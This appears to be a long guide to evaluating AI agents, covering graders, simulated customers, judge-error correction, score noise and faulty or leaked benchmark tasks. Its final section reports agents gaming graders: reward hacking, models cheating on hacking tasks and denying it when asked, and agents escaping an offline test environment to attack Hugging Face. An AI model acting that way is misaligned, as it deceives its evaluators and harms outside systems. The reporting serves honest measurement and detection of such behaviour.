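Once a team has a pass condition, it can choose the cheapest grader able to check it. The table sets out the main trade-offs.

| Grader | Cost | What it can check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Almost nothing per trial once written | Amounts, database records, tool calls, file formats | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Model judge | One or more model calls per trial, plus human labels to validate it | Tone, clarity, whether an answer follows from a document | Passes bad answers; reacts to length or order |
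| People | Minutes to more than an hour per case | Anything the reviewer is competent to judge | Disagreement, fatigue, patchy coverage |

Human grading is slow even for short texts. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours, or two to three minutes per comment, to label the comments that five models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. More complicated material takes much longer. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts comparing pairs of test plans and their code averaged 68 minutes per case.

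Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert decide what counts as good, such as a lawyer for a product that analyzes contracts. This avoids long arguments but builds that person's blind spots into every later test. If several people label outputs, they should first work independently so that their disagreements expose unclear rules. Husain and Shankar also advise against outsourcing this work, because the people who read the failures are the ones who learn how to fix the product.

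### Simulated customers

Having a language model play the customer costs little. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tried seven models in the role and paid between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation. But a simulated customer can change the result even when the agent stays the same.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers made the task easier than people did. Simulated customers stayed polite, rarely complained and gave full details at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. When a customer gives an order number without being asked, the test doesn't check whether the agent would ask for it.

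*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can make an agent look either worse or better than it is with real people. GPT-4o attempted 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants from four countries. With those in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the first gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five runs each, and an agent will occasionally fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes do. The second gap is harder to explain that way. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation predicted the first group's results less accurately.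 A company that tests only with simulated customers could miss that its product serves some customers worse than others.

Simulated customers also break their own instructions. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the customer model, and the average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each customer model did each task once, so some of that range is chance. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the score, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. A rarer fault, abandoning the goal or accepting the wrong outcome, lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points, so a weak simulated customer can make an agent look worse as well as better.

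A more expensive model doesn't always play the customer better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the seven, followed its script in 77.8% of conversations, while the open model Gemma 31B did so in 84.5% at about a tenth of the cost. These scores come from a model judge, which misses some failures. In the telephone support tasks, code found 54 conversations in which the customer failed to take a required action, and the judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them.

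A simulated customer that follows its script perfectly may still not behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried to make the behavior more human by rewriting the instructions for GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but the overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same agent still performs best.

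### How good is the judge?

A team that uses a model judge needs to measure both the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad answers it fails. When bad answers are rare, a poor judge can still agree with people most of the time. In Jain, Ahmed and colleagues' data, people rejected only about 7.5% of the comments, so a judge that passed every comment would have agreed with them about 92.5% of the time.

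The 14 models in that study came fairly close to doing this. Most passed more than 96% of the good comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the good ones. The study covers a single kind of task, and its judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models. They still show why a team should measure both rates.

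Combining judges helped, but most of the bad comments still got through. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of them. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the good comments. Extra votes add little when judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between repeated votes by the same model at 0.66 to 0.71 for recent MiniMax models and above 0.94 for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of votes carries less information than one and a half independent votes.

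The same audit measured how easily irrelevant features swayed eight judges choosing the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7. Adding harmless padding changed 55% of the small model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. More accurate judges were less biased, but these results all come from one dataset. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and also found that strong judges remained vulnerable to several of them. A team comparing two versions of its product can ask for each verdict twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and count a changed verdict as a tie.

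A model judge can be generous about one quality and strict about another, so its agreement with people on one question is little evidence that it will agree with them on the next. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same questionnaire as the people who played the customer. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than they did, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

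Husain and Shankar build a separate judge for each type of failure and validate it against 100 to 200 examples labeled by an expert. They use 10–20% of the examples in the judge's instructions and 40–45% to find and correct its mistakes. They save the remaining 40–45% for a final check. Without that last group, a team could keep adjusting the instructions until the judge worked only on the examples at hand. Anthropic also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide.

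The final group is small, so the measured rates are rough. If it contains 40 bad answers and the judge catches 24, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%.

### Correcting the judge's score

When a team knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the overall score. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge passes a good answer (its sensitivity) and q₀ the chance that it fails a bad one (its specificity). If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge will pass a share p made up of good answers that it passes correctly and bad ones that it passes by mistake:

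- p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

- θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is well known in medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. Husain and Shankar treat a failure as the "positive" result, so their true positive rate is the q₀ used here.

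Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers (q₁ = 0.95) but fails only 60% of bad ones (q₀ = 0.60), so it passes the other 40%. If it passes 80% of the refund agent's trials, the true success rate is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. Out of 1,000 trials, about 727 are good, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800.

With a judge like this, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is about 89%. Below that rate the reported score is too high, and above it the score is slightly too low. An agent that failed every time would still score 40%. If the true success rate rises by 10 points, the reported score rises by only 5.5, so a team relying on the raw score could dismiss a useful change as too small to matter.

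The correction makes the result less certain, because q₀ and q₁ are also estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. With 1,000 judged trials and 200 human labels, half on good answers and half on bad ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 64% to 82%. The raw score of 80% would appear to have an interval of only about 78% to 82%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 73%. Judging more trials would do little to narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

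The correction also depends on the judge's error rates staying the same from one version of the product to the next. Suppose a new model writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge now passes 60% of them, up from 40%. If the new agent succeeds 70% of the time, the judge will pass 84.5% of its answers. Correcting that with the old error rates gives 81%, so the new agent appears to beat the old one's 73% when it is actually worse.

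Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this reversal. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions and corrected both scores with the same error rates. The corrected scores favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends calculating q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction, separately for each model. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

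Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had more success with shared error rates. They fitted one pair of rates per judge across all the models it graded. With human labels for five models, the largest error in a model's estimated score was 1.2 percentage points. The two results may differ because a judge's error rates can be similar across models on one task and vary on another. A team can't tell whether shared rates will work for its product without labeling some answers from the new version.

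### Do teams need formal tests at all?

Many products reached their users without such tests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 15 had no set of test tasks with expected answers. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Anthropic first developed Claude Code through quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users, and added evals later. The makers of Bolt, an app-building tool, also added evals after the product was in wide use.

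Some people in the business are more skeptical of evals. *evals are a scam and were being gaslit*, written by a founder who had raised money to sell evals, concludes from conversations with engineers that most AI products don't need them. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) notes that Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, who have shipped more than fifty AI products for large companies, are noticeably less enthusiastic about evals than Husain and Shankar.

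Husain had taken the opposite view by March 2024. He writes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that unsuccessful products almost always share one root cause, the lack of a robust evaluation system. This is a consultant's impression of the projects he has seen. The claim also needs a comparison with successful products, because if most of those lacked formal tests too, the lack of tests can't explain the failures. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' interviews suggest that this may be the case, although they covered only agents that had reached real users.

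The teams without formal tests still had other ways to check their agents. Among 31 survey respondents with deployed agents, 74% had people check the results, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. In 68% of the deployed systems, a person stepped in after ten steps or fewer. An engineer who approves each action does at least part of what a formal test would do. A team that lets its agent pay refunds without approval loses that protection, so it has more reason to use formal tests.

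The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Husain and Shankar recommend that, at minimum, someone spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, with no automated graders. They say they spend 60–80% of development time on evaluation, but mostly on understanding failures. A sceptic who reads traces carefully is already doing the part they consider most important.

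Without tests, a team has more trouble judging a new model. In a survey of 27 AI companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them. At Descript, which makes video editing software, tests built from real customers' projects produce results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change, according to *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026). Anthropic says that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days, while others spend weeks testing.

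There is little evidence beyond such testimony that product evals improve products. The accounts from Descript and Anthropic report faster decisions but not more satisfied customers, and neither compares similar teams with and without evals. Anthropic also sells the models these teams are considering. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe what teams do but don't measure whether it works.

A team can check whether its tests are reliable by comparing their scores with expert judgment. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by Willison (2025), says that if a skilled human judge finds one version of a system significantly better than another, the eval should score it significantly higher, and if the two perform about equally, their scores should be close. When the scores and the expert disagree, the team should repair the eval before using it to choose a version.

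## When is a change in a test score larger than chance?

Suppose a shop's refund agent passes 80 of its 100 test tasks, and a new version passes 83. The new version may be better, but the old version's score could have moved by three points if the team had picked different tasks, run the same tasks again, or used a machine with less memory.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from the choice of tasks from the variation in the model's answers. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i and p its average over all tasks. The variance of a single pass/fail result then splits exactly into two parts:

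- p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Variance across tasks arises because some tasks are harder than others, so a different set of tasks would give a different score. The other term is the randomness in an agent's results when it repeats the same task. Agents A and B, which both average 90%, also have the same total variance, 0.09. Repeated trials will average away A's variance, which is all randomness, but not B's, which comes entirely from differences between tasks.

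Differences in how servers run the model add to the randomness between trials. Memory and time limits on the test machine can instead shift the scores of every run in the same direction, so running more trials or adding more tasks will not reveal the error.

### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For n unrelated tasks, each tried once, it is

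- √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 72% to 88%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

If each version were tested on its own set of 100 tasks, each score would have a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between the scores would have a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The scores would have to differ by 1.96 times that, or about 11 points, to meet the usual threshold for significance, which is a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20. Halving the 11-point threshold would take four times as many tasks.

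### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A team can measure the difference more precisely by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both versions pass 75, both fail 12, version 1 alone passes 5, and version 2 alone passes 8. Each task counts as +1 if only version 2 passes, −1 if only version 1 passes, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.03, a gain of 3 points. The standard deviation of the 100 values is about 0.36, so the standard error is 3.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

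McNemar's exact test uses only the 13 tasks on which the versions disagree. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 5, in either direction, happens 58% of the time in 13 tosses, so p is 0.58. Version 2 would have needed to win at least 11 of the 13 to reach significance.

Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Readers can use this rule of thumb to judge published results without task-by-task data. For scores near 80% on 500 tasks, a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

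### How much does an unchanged agent vary?

Two runs of an unchanged agent can disagree on as many tasks as runs of two different versions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran coding agents on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. In the median pair of reruns, 13% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse, about as many as when they swapped the harness. Most of these changes cancel out in the average, but the score on a single task can change a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

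In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the overall score varies between runs of the same agent. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20.

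Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and harness, and in four it rose. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding, parallel processing, hardware and the way servers group requests. In one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

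Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the team is testing. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, scored 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to make scores steadier.

These models solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, which leaves plenty of room for results to vary. Results from stronger agents may vary less. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code. Neither harness in Bjarnason and colleagues' study shortened the agent's history, so their figures don't show how much variation compaction adds.

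Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume that every run uses the same 500 tasks. Wang objects to measuring noise only by the variation between reruns. Suppose two models answer true/false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 out of 100 right while the other gets 52. Rerunning the test would always give the same scores, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

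The right calculation depends on the claim. If a shop wants to know only whether its agent still handles 30 specific policy cases, it can treat those cases as fixed. If it wants to predict how the agent will do with next month's customers, it has to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in the other harness, with a full standard error of 2.1 points. Reruns and the choice of tasks each contributed a standard error of 1.5 points, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

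A difference that is statistically significant in one run can lose significance when runs are combined. On 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, one harness scored 3.4 points lower than another, a significant difference (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

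Correcting for multiple comparisons matters when a team tests many changes. If none of 20 changes has any effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies this method to every pair of models in a test, not just the pairs a team chooses to report.

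### Memory, time limits and other machine settings

An agent that writes software also runs it, so the machine it runs on affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendation to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

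The gain had two causes: fewer infrastructure errors, and enough resources for approaches that had been impossible before. Under strict enforcement, the system stopped a task if it exceeded its allocation even briefly, and 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended amount cut this to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the affected trials would have failed anyway. Above that amount, the agent could use approaches that need more resources. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data science packages, which uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. With no limit, the score was almost 4 points higher than at three times the recommendation, while errors fell by only 1.6 points.

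The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten trials each, providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points on coding leaderboards with skepticism unless the test settings are documented and matched.

The effect of time limits is harder to assess because none of these sources reports a test that changed only the limit. An agent completes fewer steps in the time allowed when its provider's servers are slow, so its score can depend on how busy the provider is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard limits, and 92.1% with four-hour limits and corrected tasks. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. The corrections could explain much of these gains. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects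 in 28 of the 89 tasks, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points.

The benchmark's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's approach, running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and leading models rarely run out of time. New tasks, prompts or resource limits require running every agent again, while a change to the grader only requires regrading old trials, and the version number shows which is needed. A product team could use the same rule for its own tests. The team should also test the agent under the limits it will have in the product, because customers may not be able to wait eight hours for a result.

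### Related tasks count for less

The standard error formula assumes unrelated tasks. Suppose the shop's 100 tasks are really 20 situations, each written in five ways. An agent that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the other four. If m is the number of tasks per group and ρ the correlation between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

- 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If tasks come in groups of five (m = 5) and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the variance of the score is three times what it would be for independent tasks. For a score of 80% on 100 tasks, the standard error rises from 4 to 6.9 percentage points, so the 100 tasks give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

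Miller introduced a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to language model tests. Let sᵢ be the score on task i and s̄ the average score. Then

- clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group. If results within groups are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction made the standard error three times as large. On another reading test it added only 10%. To compare two versions, a team applies the same formula to the task-by-task differences.

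The correlation varies widely between kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 among school maths problems generated from the same template, but only 0.037 among SWE-bench tasks from the same software project. Even with this low correlation, 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Drawing the 40 tasks from eight projects removed this loss.

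Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole projects, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the simple interval to match, which raised the figure to 94–95%.

Repeated trials of the same task are also related, so five trials on each of 100 tasks should not be counted as 500 separate tasks. At an 80% pass rate, counting them that way gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If the agent always passes the same 80 tasks, the standard error is actually 4 points, however often the team repeats them. Averaging the trials for each task first, then calculating the error across tasks, corrects this. Such mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)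 cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Small test sets

If an agent passes all 20 of its tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true value too rarely on small tests. For small tests with grouped tasks, the researchers recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly.

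For a single score on unrelated tasks, they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

- (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 passes out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, while the simple interval has zero width. For 80 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%, only about a point lower than the simple interval. The choice of formula therefore matters most for regression evals, which an agent should pass nearly every time.

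### A procedure for 50, 200 or 1,000 tasks

1. Decide how large a change would affect the decision.
2. Run the current version twice with identical machine settings, and record the share of tasks whose outcome changes. Call it f.
3. Run the new version on the same tasks, alternating with the old one so that both face similar server conditions. Record the share of tasks on which a single trial of each gives different outcomes. Call it d.
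4. With one trial per task, use McNemar's exact test. With several, average each task's results and calculate the standard error of the differences, allowing for related tasks.

The share f measures randomness. The remainder, t = d − f, is roughly the variance caused by real differences between the versions that help on some tasks and hurt on others. With n tasks and K trials of each version per task, Miller's formula for the smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time becomes approximately

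- 2.8 × √((t + f/K)/n)

The table uses f = 12% and d = 16%, plausible values for two similar versions that succeed about 80% of the time.

| Tasks | Gap needed for significance, one trial | Detectable 80% of the time, one trial | Five trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 16 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 8 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 2 points | 2 points |

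These figures agree with Liu and Han's estimate that 445 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points. The figures for 50 tasks and one trial are optimistic, because the versions would differ on only about eight tasks, and the new version would have to pass all eight for the exact test to find a significant difference. A set of 50 is enough to catch a serious fault or confirm a major improvement, but not to show whether a new sentence in the instructions raised the score by 3 points. For a change that small, reading the traces of the tasks whose results changed will be more informative than the score.

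If adding a task takes no more effort than adding a trial, adding tasks is always better. A run of 200 trials can detect a change of about 10 points if it covers 50 tasks four times each, and 8 points if it covers 200 tasks once each. Even unlimited trials on the 50 tasks would only match one trial on each of the 200. But writing a good task takes an expert's time, so repeating each task a few times is often an easier way to gain precision. Repeats lose most of their value once f/K falls below t, which in this example happens after three trials. A team that also wants to know how consistently its agent succeeds needs the repeats anyway.

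Repeats help most when the two versions are similar. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repeats help less when a team switches models, because different models can do different tasks. In Liu and Han's study, changing the model altered 26% of outcomes on the hard tasks, twice as many as rerunning the same model did. With those values, running each of 200 tasks five times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable change only from 10 points to 8.

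A test with 1,000 tasks can distinguish a change of 3.5 points from chance, but different limits on memory and processing power changed Anthropic's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. With a test of that size, a team gains more from checking that both versions ran under the same conditions than from adding another 1,000 tasks.

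## When do benchmark scores fail to predict how a product will work?

A team can measure an agent's benchmark score precisely, on matched machines, and still misjudge how the agent will work in the team's product. Some benchmark tasks are nearly impossible to pass without luck or inside knowledge, and a model may have seen the answers to others during training. Some agents fool the grader. Companies choose which results to publish, and the tasks may have little in common with what customers ask for. Yet different benchmarks rank models in largely the same order, so their scores are still useful for some decisions.

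### Faulty tasks

Every task in SWE-bench Verified is a bug that an open-source project's programmers have already fixed. An agent receives a description of the bug and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The project's programmers wrote these tests with their own fix in mind, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

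OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes this problem in the original SWE-bench, along with vague bug descriptions and unreliable test environments. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

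One faulty task involves pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The task is to make the diagrams show type hints, a programmer's notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name, even though the name isn't in the task description. If an agent writes a correct fix but gives its function a different name, the tests fail with an import error before they can check the fix.

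Another task concerns a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). According to the description, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original fix also dealt with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

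The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If an honest agent can't pass any of them, it can score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9% in February 2026. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the other 362 tasks may contain more faults, including tests that accept bad fixes.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 trials. A model judge narrowed these to 307, which 14 people then reviewed. The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The model judge had rejected a much larger share, but it leaned towards strictness. When Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the judge's audit on 74 tasks, it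 accepted five that the first judge had rejected and rejected none that the first judge had accepted.

In one rejected database task, the reference answer came from a faulty formula for distances on the globe, so an agent that corrected the formula failed. Four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark set in simulated apps, were impossible because of a fault outside the benchmark. The software that connected the tasks to Harbor, the researchers' testing system, never triggered the events the grader needed. Princeton HAL's cleaned version of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, omits 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors.

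Faulty tasks lower every agent's score, so comparisons between agents remain roughly fair while scores are low, but they become less reliable as scores rise. If 16 of 100 tasks are impossible, they account for about a quarter of the failures of an agent that solves 40 tasks, and four-fifths of the failures of an agent that solves 80. Any further gain by the second agent has to come mostly from the four sound tasks it hasn't solved or from lucky guesses at names like "get_annotation".

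Designers can catch some faults by running a known solution through the grader, as Harbor requires. Shi and colleagues found that four of SWE-bench Verified's reference fixes failed. Running a known solution wouldn't catch the pyreverse fault, because the original fix uses the expected name. To find that kind of fault, somebody has to read failed attempts and judge whether they should have passed.

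### Leaked answers

The bugs and fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and many companies train models on text from the same projects. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the tests require a setting, "edit_only", that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the information that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

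OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, a model judge checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't revealed too much.

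This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. The effect is probably largest on faulty tasks, since a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the tests unfairly require.

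An agent can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed traces from 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. It found that GPT-5 had used an answer or walkthrough from the internet to solve a puzzle in three cases, and o3 had in one. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent may be able to open a newer version of the project where the bug is already fixed. Shi and colleagues found tasks whose identifiers let an agent look up the answer in a public dataset, and others with the answer in a file the agent could read.

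The usual remedies are to block internet access, hide the identifiers and keep the tasks private. But blocking access can fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's grader.

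OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified and advises other companies to stop reporting them. In February 2026 it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks, instead. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But SWE-bench Pro also has faulty tasks. Shi and colleagues found one that requires log messages in an exact format that isn't in the instructions, and 15 of the benchmark's reference fixes were invalid.

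Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified for experiments that hold the model constant, such as the studies of rerun noise described earlier. Leaked answers matter less in these experiments because the model has memorized the same ones in every run. They are a much bigger problem when comparing two companies' models, whose training data may include different benchmark tasks.

### Agents that fool the grader

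Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. If a check has a loophole, the model may learn to use it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes agents that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task's setup. METR doesn't attribute this to misunderstanding, because the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

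In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The institute counted it as cheating when a model searched the web for existing solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the test software for answers. The rates count attempts, and the institute's researchers check traces by hand before they publish capability scores, so the figures don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false.

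The security company Gray Swan tests for cheating on ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
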